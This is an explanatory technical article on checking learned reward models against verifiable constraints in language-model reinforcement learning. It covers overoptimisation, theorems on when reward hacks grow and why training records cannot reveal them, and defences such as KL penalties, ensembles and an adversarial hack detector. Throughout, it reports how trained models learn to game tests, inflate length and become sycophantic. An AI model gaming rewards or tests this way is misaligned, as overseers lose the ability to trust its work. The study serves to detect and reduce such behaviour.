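# Checking Learned Reward Models Against Verifiable Constraints in Reinforcement Learning

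## The two reward signals and how they fail

Reinforcement learning starts with a language model that has already learned to continue text and, usually, to follow instructions. Developers give the model many prompts, score its answers, and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The scores come from reward models and verifiable constraints. A *reward model* is a neural network that developers train, usually on people's choices between pairs of answers, to give any answer a numerical score. It can score everything the language model produces, but its scores contain errors, which the language model learns to exploit during training. A *verifiable constraint* is a condition that an acceptable answer must meet and that a program can test, such as the code passing a unit test or the final number matching the known result. Such a test is far more reliable than a reward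 model, though it also makes errors. Many prompts have no test, a test covers only part of what people want from an answer, and some tests are impractical to run every time. Developers can therefore score every answer with the reward model, then test a chosen subset and find the reward model's errors by looking at where the test results and the scores disagree. Testing a subset this way is an *audit*, and each run of a test on one answer is a *check*.

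### From reward to update

A language model assigns probabilities to the next word or word fragment and so, over a whole answer, to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning this probability distribution is the *policy*. A training step begins with a batch of prompts. The policy generates responses to each, and one such sample is a *rollout*. A reward source gives every rollout a number, its reward, and the training algorithm converts rewards into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse a rollout did than a baseline. The update then follows the gradient that Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give in its standard form:

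$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{A}(q,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid q)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $a$ the response, $\pi_\theta$ the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\hat{A}$ the advantage. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a rollout with zero advantage contributes nothing.

Algorithms differ in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, commonly trains an extra network, often as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that network. It samples $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

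$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every word in response $i$ receives the same advantage. To keep the policy from changing too fast, the algorithm clips large steps and penalises the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of a reference model.

A later variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division and uses $r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)$ alone. Groups of four responses are enough to show the difference.

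| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages with division | Advantages without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined, set to 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.51, 0.50, 0.50, 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | 0.01, 0, 0, −0.01 |

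With division, the lone success in the top row earns a larger advantage than either success in the row below it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the size of a prompt's update is proportional to the group's standard deviation if the algorithm divides by it, and to the square of the standard deviation if it does not. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, division raised the share of the training signal that falls on very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. Whether that is a defect depends on the aim. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that removing the division also gives less weight to questions the model almost always fails but occasionally solves, and those may be the ones worth learning from.

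The bottom row of the table matters more for auditing. A reward model might well return four nearly equal scores like these, and the differences might be only noise. Dividing by the standard deviation scales them up to full-sized advantages, so an error of one hundredth of a point can change the policy as much as a real success elsewhere.

### Three kinds of proxy reward

Training optimises a *proxy reward*, a signal that stands in for what the developers want. A *hack* is a response that the proxy reward favours even though it fails the intended task. Auditing studies use three kinds of proxy, and results for one kind do not always hold for the others.

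Learned reward models are the most familiar. To build one, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, took a pretrained language model, removed the layer that outputs words and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. The training data consist of comparisons: a prompt, two responses, and a label for the preferred one. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, under which a response $y$ beats a response $y'$ with probability

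$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(r(y)-r(y'))\right)}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability that the formula assigns to the choices in the data. The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities. A score of 2.3 therefore does not mean "correct" or "acceptable", and an audit that compares scores with pass-or-fail verdicts must first put them on a common scale. The labels are also noisy. Coste and colleagues note that human annotators typically agree on 60 to 75% of pairs, and report about the same accuracy on held-out comparisons for their own reward models, which were trained on simulated preferences.

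A *judge* is a language model that developers prompt to score responses, often against a written list of criteria. It needs no comparison data, it can write out an assessment before it gives a number, and developers can change its standards by editing the prompt. But its scores for the same response vary. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 grade the same short story repeatedly and found a standard deviation of four to five points out of 100.

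The remaining kind of proxy is a weak automatic test, such as two or three unit tests from a much longer suite, or a search for a known answer string. It is a program, like a verifiable constraint, but it counts as a proxy because training optimises it while a stronger test serves as the standard. Experimenters like this arrangement because the stronger test can be used to grade every response reliably, which is hard to do for essays or advice.

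Even the stronger test checks only a necessary condition. A response that violates the constraint is unacceptable whatever the reward model's score, but one that satisfies it may still be poor. A program can pass every unit test and still be unreadable or insecure, and a solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. A high score on a response that fails the check is therefore strong evidence that the reward model is wrong, while a passed check only partly supports a high score.

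### What "dense" and "sparse" mean

Researchers call reward models dense and verifiable constraints sparse, but they use the words for three separate properties.

| Property | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | A score for every prompt | A check for only a few prompts |
| Grain | A graded score | Pass or fail only |
| Timing | A score for every step | One verdict at the end |

These properties can vary independently. A reward model usually covers every prompt and gives a graded score, but it gives that score once, at the end of the response. When a training set contains only mathematics problems, matching final answers also covers every prompt, but it returns just pass or fail. *DeepSeekMath* changed just the timing of learned rewards for a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, and scoring each reasoning step gave better results than scoring only the end. Auditing depends mainly on coverage,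 because the proxy scores every response and the checks apply to some of them.

### Why training needs differences within a group

Grain matters for another reason, visible in the third row of the table of advantages. When all responses in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing, whether the responses all failed or all succeeded. If each response passes independently with probability $p$, the chance of such a tied group is

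$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With groups of eight, the chance that all responses get the same reward is under 1% for a prompt that the policy solves half the time, 43% for one it solves a tenth of the time, and 66% for one it solves a twentieth of the time. Using the solve rates in Big-Math, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups are tied overall. Larger groups help, but Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 5% success rate needs 69 responses to recover 95% of the signal that an unlimited group would give.

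Bansal, Amer and colleagues (October 2026) reported a much starker figure in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to rewrite users' questions into better search queries. Before training, they sampled a group of eight rewrites per question, ran each search once, and scored the same results with several reward functions. With a pass-or-fail reward based on whether a passage containing the answer ranked high enough, only 6.5% of groups had any difference in reward, and therefore a usable gradient. The share rose to 17.5% with a stepped retrieval score and 41.4% with a finely graded one. Adding a judge with expert-written criteria raised it to between 43.9% and 44.6%.

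The 6.5% figure comes from one task and one untrained model. It reflects only how coarse the pass-or-fail reward is, because that reward was available for every question. It also doesn't show that the task was too hard. Bansal and colleagues report that all eight rewrites failed in 18.3% of groups. If both figures describe the same groups, all eight passed in about three quarters of them, and the gradient vanished mostly because the model was already succeeding. The graded rewards still left more than half the groups tied.

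Restoring the gradient did not by itself produce a good search tool. When users' questions went to the search engine unchanged, 71.9% had an answer among the top three passages. Training on the pass-or-fail reward gave 68.0%, and training on the graded retrieval score gave 71.9% again. Only the versions with the judge did better, at up to 74.0%. The pass-or-fail run is not fully comparable with the graded runs, because only the graded runs replaced tied groups with fresh samples. None of these rewards was a learned reward model. Tied groups would give a reward model no gradient either, but they would be rare, because a network that outputs a real number seldom returns exactly the same value twice. This makes reward models attractive, but it is a drawback when all eight responses fail the real task. A verifiable constraint then yields no update, whereas a reward model still ranks the eight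 failures and trains the policy towards the one it scores highest.

### Overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard demonstration of how optimising against a learned reward model can fail. It measures how far a policy can raise its reward model score before true quality suffers. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the measure of true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning with PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

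The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it for a while, levelled off and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Setting the derivative of the reinforcement-learning curve to zero puts its peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so a smaller $\beta$ moves the peak further out. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more comparisons helped as well, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. The best-of-$n$ formula passed a real test of prediction: Gao and colleagues chose it on data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then found that it held up to $n = 60{,}000$.

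Random noise in the proxy cannot account for the fall in true quality. Suppose the proxy score were the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Selecting for high proxy scores would partly select for high noise, so true quality would rise by only the fraction $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ of the apparent gain, but it would still rise. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline chiefly to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were consistently better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the policy will keep adding length after it has stopped helping.

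A KL penalty did not fix this. In the study's runs, it acted like early stopping, limiting how far the policy moved without raising the gold score at any given distance. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons should help more. Assuming the constants stay fixed and distances add up, splitting a run into $k$ rounds raises the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites the study for these diminishing returns.

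The obvious weakness is that the gold model is itself a learned network and does not measure what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the curves might not hold for stronger policies.

Later work has mostly confirmed the rise and fall. Coste and colleagues reproduced it with openly available models, and also flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. They found the KL penalty more useful than the 2022 study had. A strong penalty stopped the decline but clearly reduced quality. A penalty twenty times weaker was enough when they trained five reward models and used the lowest of the five scores, or lowered the average where the five disagreed, at least for the 3,000 training steps they ran. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*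 (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging quality. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula deserves less confidence than the curve's general shape.

In September 2026 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to a question the 2022 study had left open, namely how much optimisation a given quantity of preference data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion, and their largest dataset 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

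$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Beyond $K \approx \log M$, further optimisation brings nothing and risks harm. Taken at face value the law is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix a reward model with more of the same data: once data are the limit, doubling the gain means raising $M$ to its fourth power, from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling and a direct reweighting of responses, so the law remains untested under reinforcement learning.

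Judges fail in the same way. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to write short stories, using the same model as the judge and Claude Opus 4.1 as a stand-in for a human expert. The scores from Opus rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred steps. Even at the best checkpoint, training on the weaker Qwen judge achieved only 8% of the improvement from training directly on the Opus scores. In a second setting, where Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments, the figure was 39%. Ye and Benton also found the damage hard to reverse, which is a reason to look for errors during training rather than afterward.

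The evidence from these studies is more limited for automatic tests. Bansal and colleagues trained policies on their graded retrieval score alone. The policy rewarded for results in the top ten did three points worse on the top three than the policy rewarded for the top three. They interpret this as overfitting to the cutoff, but they ran each setup only once.

The two kinds of proxy also differ in structure, so rates of hacking measured against weak unit tests are a poor guide to the rates under a reward model, even though advantages are computed the same way for both. A pass-or-fail test can give a hack at most the reward that a sound response earns. A hack that passes therefore ties with a sound response in the same group, and it gains ground only if the policy finds it more often. A reward model can score the hack higher. The sound response then receives the smaller advantage, possibly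 a negative one, and training replaces it with the hack. A reward model's errors also grow as the policy moves away from the comparisons the model was trained on, whereas the faults of a fixed test stay the same.

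## Why a reward model cannot reveal its own errors

The proxy reward rises whether the policy is learning the task or learning to hack, so developers who watch only that reward cannot tell which is happening. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) formalizes this familiar worry, with theorems on when hacks multiply and whether any data recorded during training could expose them. The paper's proxy is a weak automatic pass/fail test, so some of the results change for a learned reward model.

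### When reward rises and correctness falls

The analysis divides responses into three groups. Correct responses pass the test and do the task, hacks pass without doing the task, and rejected responses fail. Let $p$ be the probability that a response passes and $q$ the hacked share, the fraction of passing responses that are hacks. The expected reward is simply $p$, so shifting probability from correct responses to hacks costs the policy nothing. The probability of a correct response is $p(1-q)$, and it changes at the rate

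$$(1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q$$

where a dot marks a rate of change. Suppose 60% of responses pass and a third of those are hacks. If the pass rate climbs by three points per step, correctness gains two points. If the hacked share climbs by four points in the same step, correctness loses 2.4. Reward has gone up and correctness has gone down. Moya and colleagues prove that a run contains an earlier and a later policy related in this way exactly when $p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$ at some moment. The proof assumes an idealised form of training, in which the parameters move continuously in the direction that raises expected reward fastest.

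What makes the hacked share grow? For each group $S$, let $s_S$ be the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of that group fastest, with $G$ for correct responses, $H$ for hacks and $N$ for rejected ones. The hacked share grows when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The term with $q$ is *hack bias*. Hacks receive reward, so they pull the update towards themselves in proportion to their share of the passing responses. This pull is never negative, and for fixed directions it grows with that share. The other term is *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive when the changes that make correct responses more likely than rejected ones increase the likelihood of hacks even more. For example, suppose rejected answers are often badly formatted, correct answers are usually tidy, and hacks are always tidy. A policy that learns tidy formatting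 from its correct answers will then produce more hacks. Leakage can also be negative, and the hacked share falls if leakage is negative enough to outweigh hack bias.

In the simplest case, a policy chooses among one correct response, one hack and one rejected response, with a separate parameter for each. The hack then gains on the correct response whenever it is already the more common of the two. In real networks the responses share parameters, so the starting proportions alone don't determine whether the hack gains. Moya and colleagues simulated a small problem in which two thirds of responses passed at the start. With an initial hacked share of 10%, correctness rose throughout. With 30% it rose and then fell, and with 50% it fell from the beginning. They then held the initial share at 30% and changed only the rejected responses, which changed the leakage. At a leakage of +1 correctness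 soon declined, and at −1 it declined later. At −3, much larger in magnitude than the initial hack bias of 1.2, it never declined. Two runs that start with the same pass rate and the same number of hacks can therefore differ in whether correctness declines.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, with GRPO to convert six digits into twelve by a given rule, but the test checked only the last two digits. Over 20 rounds, the pass rate on new problems rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern. Before reinforcement learning began, they had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations that included hacks, and 56% of its passing responses were already hacks. The experiment therefore shows how quickly training amplifies an existing hack, but it does not measure how readily a model discovers one.

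### Three limits on what the training record can show

The table below gives invented numbers for one prompt. Three responses pass the test, and all others fail.

| Response | Recorded reward | Probability before training | Probability after | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Correct | Hack |
| B | 1 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Correct | Hack |
| C | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Hack | Correct |
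| All others | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Wrong | Wrong |

The pass rate rose from 60% to 90% in both worlds. Training went badly in World 1, where correctness fell from 40% to 30% and hacks tripled, but went well in World 2, where correctness rose from 20% to 60%.

If the same training is run in each world, with the same prompts, test, starting policy and random numbers, the policy produces the same first response, the test returns the same result, and the algorithm makes the same update. The next response is then also the same, and so on to the end of the run. The two worlds therefore produce identical records, even if the records include every parameter, probability and gradient. All three impossibility results depend on this argument.

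*Detection* means telling whether any hacks exist. World 1 has the same records as a world in which A, B and C are all correct, so any alarm that goes off in one also goes off in the other. A monitor's detection rate when hacks exist therefore equals its false-alarm rate when there are none.

*Identification* means telling which passing responses are hacks. Hacks exist in both World 1 and World 2, so knowing that they exist doesn't settle whether C is one. A monitor that uses only the record must give C the same label in both worlds, so the label is wrong in one of them. If the monitor chooses the label at random, its error probability is still at least one half in one of the worlds.

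*Selective control* means making hacks less likely without making correct responses less likely. In World 1, this requires the probability of C to fall and the combined probability of A and B to hold steady or rise. World 2 requires the reverse. A controller that uses only the record makes the same update in both worlds, so it must fail in at least one, even if it doesn't try to identify every hack. Moya and colleagues illustrated this conflict by simulating two such worlds and testing a penalty on large reward gradients, which needs no labels. Training without the penalty always met the requirement in one world and never in the other. Training with the strongest penalty met it less than a quarter of the time in the world where unpenalized training had failed, and never in the other.

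### How much depends on the premises

Moya and colleagues assume that the test never rejects a correct response, though real tests sometimes do. Dropping the assumption does not fix the monitor. It only adds possible worlds, and the pairs of worlds that cause the problem remain. It does complicate the growth condition, because a policy can become less correct by giving fewer of the correct answers that the test wrongly rejects, even while its hacks decline.

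The theorems also assume a fixed test. If developers add test cases during training, or retrain a reward model on new human comparisons, the two worlds can produce different records, because the new verdicts depend on which responses are actually correct. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because these changes bring in outside information.

The argument about identical records also applies to a learned reward model, because it assumes only that the scoring function is fixed and that the truth does not affect the scores. Rewards need not be pass or fail. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had already proved a version for graded rewards. They studied reinforcement-learning agents in general, which move between states and observe a reward between 0 and 1 that may differ from the true one. If any kind of corruption is possible,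 every world has a counterpart in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ but the corruption keeps the observed rewards the same. The agent's true rewards in the two worlds add up to a constant, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. They measured failure by regret, the shortfall in true reward compared with the best possible policy, and proved that any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

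The growth condition does not carry over so neatly, because a reward model can score a hack above a correct response. In the three-response example, let $r_G$ and $r_H$ be the scores of the correct response and the hack, $p_G$ and $p_H$ their probabilities, and $\bar r$ the policy's average score. The log-ratio of hack to correct response then grows at the rate

$$p_H(r_H - \bar r) - p_G(r_G - \bar r)$$

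Suppose 90% of responses are correct and 10% are hacks, and a learned reward model scores the correct ones 0.7 and the hacks 0.9. The average score is 0.72, so training makes hacks more likely and correct responses less likely from the first step, even though hacks start out rarer.

The premise most open to objection is that a guarantee must hold in every possible world, since many of those worlds are absurd. In one, a program that sorts any list is the hack, and a program that only returns stored answers to the visible tests is the correct solution. Nobody who has read both programs would believe that. Moya and colleagues accept this objection, and say that a monitor may succeed on a particular task and that knowing what the task requires can rule out the worlds their proofs depend on.

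Every world consistent with the recorded rewards gives the training record the same probability, so by Bayes' rule, training does not change the odds between World 1 and World 2. A monitor can still identify hacks reliably, but its accuracy comes from what its designers already knew about the task, which they can apply to the responses in the record. The comparisons used to train a reward model are knowledge of this kind. Held-out comparisons can measure the reward model's accuracy, but only on responses similar to the ones compared.

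General assumptions, such as that errors are rare, help only a little. Everitt and colleagues considered environments in which only two states have corrupted rewards, most states are good, and the agent can reach any state. An agent that maximises observed reward can still suffer nearly the greatest possible regret (0.99 out of 1 with a hundred risky states), and so can an agent that treats observed rewards as evidence and maximises its best estimate of true reward. Each agent prefers one state, and in the worst case that state's reward is corrupted. A low average error rate gives little protection because optimisation favours states with high observed reward, even when that reward is wrong.

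Their remedy is richer data. Suppose an agent can learn a state's reward without being in that state, from several vantage points, at most $k$ of which give false readings. The agent can then learn every true reward if each state is visible either from a vantage point known to be safe or from more than $2k$ vantage points, where a majority vote must be right. They say several methods could meet this condition, including occasional careful human evaluation under safe conditions, which is close to an audit. The guarantee requires that every state can be evaluated this way, whereas verifiable constraints usually cover only some of what matters. Moya and colleagues' remedy, projected audit correction, also relies on correctness labels for a sample of passing responses.

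### Penalties, caution and ensembles

Several common defences use no new labels. They can still work, but each relies on an assumption about where the errors lie.

The KL penalty relies on the starting policy. In idealised training that starts from the reference policy with pass rate $p_0$, a penalty of weight $\beta$ keeps the KL divergence below $(1-p_0)/\beta$. The probability of a hack can then change by at most the square root of half that bound, so hacks must stay rare if the starting policy rarely hacks and the penalty is strong. For a policy that starts out passing half the time, guaranteeing a change of at most ten percentage points takes a weight of 25. At a weight of 0.2, the limit on the change exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Coste and colleagues needed a weight of 0.2 to stop overoptimisation of a single reward model, so the penalty may work well in practice even without a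 theoretical guarantee, though their rewards were on a different scale.

The penalty also limits how far the policy moves, whatever the direction. Moya and colleagues give the example of a related penalty that keeps the ratio between the probabilities of two passing responses, one correct and one a hack, at its starting value. If the policy has already learned to prefer the correct response, this penalty pushes it back towards the hack.

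Another precaution is *quantilisation*, which means choosing at random among all options that score above a threshold instead of taking the top one. Everitt and colleagues show that if 0.1% of states are corrupted, an agent that does this has an average regret of at most about 0.06. By the same formula, the limit is 0.19 when 1% are corrupted and 0.53 when 10% are. The result assumes that good, high-scoring options are plentiful, and they describe their general version of the method as unsuitable for practical use. They also show that simply adding randomness to an agent's choices does not give the same protection, because there may be many routes to a single corrupted state.

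Reward-model ensembles look more like the majority vote in the theory, but that vote requires a limit on how many voters can be wrong at once. Coste and colleagues trained their five reward models on identical data, varying only the random starting values of the layer that outputs the score and the order of the training examples. Taking the lowest of the five scores blocks a hack as long as at least one model does not overrate it, so it can remove errors peculiar to some of the models. Those errors evidently matter, because in best-of-$n$ sampling, ensembles improved final quality over single reward models by up to about 30%, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. But if the comparisons favour long answers, all five models will learn to favour them, and their agreement will make the scores seem reliable. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the conservative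 ensembles reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it.

### A detector inside the reward model

A more ambitious approach examines the reward model's internal state instead of its score. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a small network that takes the activations just before the final score and estimates the probability that a response is genuine. They call this network the Auditor, but "detector" is a better name because it runs no checks of the kind discussed here.

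The detector is trained against an adversary, a copy of the language model trained with PPO to earn high scores from a frozen reward model while avoiding detection. The detector is updated on the adversary's responses. Its examples of genuine responses are the preferred answers from the comparison data, which the researchers validated against ground-truth measures for each task. Its examples of hacks are adversarial responses that score higher than the preferred answer but gained their score by moving away from the rejected answer in a different direction in activation space than the preferred answer did.

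After this contest the detector is frozen, and ordinary training of a fresh policy begins. The reward becomes

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $A$ the detector's probability that the response is genuine, and $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. A response with $A = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 2$ keeps 4% of its reward. The formula presupposes positive scores, since shrinking a negative score towards zero would raise it.

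Beigi and colleagues tested for sycophancy (here, abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees), excessive length, and code that games visible tests. The table shows two of these three failures for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training signal | Information added to the score | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
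| Reward model alone | None | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With KL penalty | Starting policy | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of an ensemble | Other reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Retrained reward model | Adversary's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Reward model with detector | Adversary's responses and validated genuine examples | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

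The detector removed most of the sycophancy that training had added and kept nearly all of the gain in helpfulness. Plain training had raised the average response length from 142 to 341 tokens (words or word fragments), and the detector brought it down to 157. Code gaming remained well above its starting level. The same ranking held for two other models, with GPT-4 classifying which programs counted as gaming.

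On 500 genuine responses and 500 hacks, all with high rewards, the reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the hacks. The detector's scores averaged 0.89 and 0.21, and those of GPT-4, which read only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34. This test favoured the detector, because the genuine responses came from the same pool as its training examples. A broader measure is AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random genuine response above a random hack. It averaged 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Beigi and colleagues also report error rates of only 4 to 9%, but these must come from a different set of responses than the AUC figures, because for length bias they imply an AUC of at least 0.89 and the reported value is 0.79.

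The method's success does not contradict the impossibility results, because a reward model's activations, like its score, are the same in World 1 and World 2. The activations may separate responses into two clusters, but other information is needed to identify which cluster contains the hacks. Here it comes from the human comparisons, the ground-truth measures and an assumption about what hacks look like. When Beigi and colleagues replaced the selected hacks with random negative examples, the AUC fell to 0.58. Selecting adversarial responses only by how far they outscored the preferred answer brought it to 0.78, close to the 0.80 obtained with hacks confirmed by task measures. Most of the detector's performance therefore seems to depend on the assumption that a response from this adversary is probably a hack if it outscores the answer humans preferred. That is reasonable for an adversary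 trained to cheat, but it may become less safe as policies learn to write answers that are really better than those in the comparison data.

The knowledge is also fairly specific to the type of failure. Detectors trained on sycophancy and tested on length bias, or the reverse, reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, but transfer to or from code gaming reached only 0.55 to 0.62. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss failures that align with human preferences and failures caused by faults in the comparisons themselves. If a reward model had accurately learned its annotators' mistake, the detector would have nothing unusual to find.

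## Estimating a reward model's error from a few checks

Checks provide information that a training record lacks. Developers can usually run them on only a small share of rollouts, so they must estimate the reward model's error on thousands of rollouts from its error on a few hundred.

### What an audit can measure

Suppose developers check 400 responses, of which 272 pass and 128 fail. Each response also has a reward model score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The developers can compute several measures of the reward model's error from these 400 pairs of scores and check results.

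- *Average bias* is the mean residual, where a residual is the verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) minus the score. If the scores average 0.80 and 68% of the responses pass, the mean residual is −0.12.
- *Calibration* compares scores with pass rates level by level. If a reward model is well calibrated, 90% of the responses it scores at 0.9 pass.
- The *false-pass rate* at a score threshold is the share of responses above the threshold that fail. If 250 responses score above 0.8 and 40 of them fail, the rate is 16%. Some authors divide by all failures instead, which here gives 31%.
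- *Ranking agreement* usually means AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the AUC used earlier for the detector, applied here to scores: the probability that a random passing response scores higher than a random failing one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no rescaling.

Average bias matters for judging how good the policy is, but it has little effect on training, because adding a constant to all the scores in a GRPO group leaves every advantage unchanged. The update depends mainly on how the reward model orders and spaces the responses within a group. The false-pass rate matters most when developers keep every response that scores above a threshold.

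Measures that pool responses from many prompts can miss this. Suppose 90% of responses to prompt A and 10% of responses to prompt B pass, and the reward model scores every response to A at 0.9 and every response to B at 0.1. It has no average bias, perfect calibration, and a pooled AUROC of 0.90. But every advantage is zero because the reward model does not distinguish between responses to the same prompt. Its AUROC within each prompt is 0.5, no better than chance.

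Ranking errors also differ in how much harm they do. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed how errors affect policy-gradient training, using a simplified policy and a single prompt. A response that scores below the policy's average generally loses probability anyway, so it seldom matters if its score is too low, unless it is one of the best responses. Some errors help, because a mediocre response with a positive advantage can gain probability and stall training for a long time when it is more common than the best response, and scoring it too low avoids the stall. Ordinary ranking accuracy treats all these errors the same. Shang and colleagues built versions that account for the harm, and these usually correlated better with the results of training on learned reward models, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

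### Why good average agreement can hide a bad tail

Training makes high-scoring responses more common, so errors among the top scores do more damage than their number suggests. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show this exactly for best-of-$N$ sampling. Let $u$ be a response's score quantile among responses to the same prompt, and $Q(u)$ the probability that a response at that quantile passes. The top scorer among $N$ responses then passes with probability

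$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

The factor $N u^{N-1}$ concentrates near $u = 1$ as $N$ grows. At $N = 64$, nearly half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores.

For example, suppose $Q(u) = u$, so the chance of passing rises steadily with the score. The AUROC is 0.83, and the highest-scoring of 64 responses passes 98% of the time. Suppose instead that every response in the top 1% of scores is a hack that fails the check. The overall pass rate falls only from 50% to 49% and the AUROC to 0.81, but the best of 64 now passes just 51% of the time. A random audit of 400 responses would include about four from that top 1%.

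Optimizing against a reward model can fail even if the model's errors average zero at every level of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives an example of a proxy that scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but adds large random errors, averaging zero, to the middling ones. An extremely high score then almost always belongs to a middling response with a large positive error. Gui and colleagues prove that if the errors vary most for the worst responses, best-of-$N$ can do worse than random selection. In one of their simulations where quality declined, ranking accuracy was still 0.83.

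Accuracy on the best responses can also make up for errors on the rest. In a theoretical calculation, *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that a proxy that ranks the best tenth of responses correctly but misjudges the others nearly achieves the best possible win rate at moderate KL divergence.

It is less clear how often real reward models have a harmful tail. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of learned reward model and task, using answers that programs could verify. Harmful tails were rare and occurred only in code generation. They also had four reward models score 256 answers per mathematics problem. When the models received both question and answer, none showed a statistically supported decline in correctness. When one of them received only the answer, correctness peaked at $N = 4$ and was six points lower at $N = 256$.

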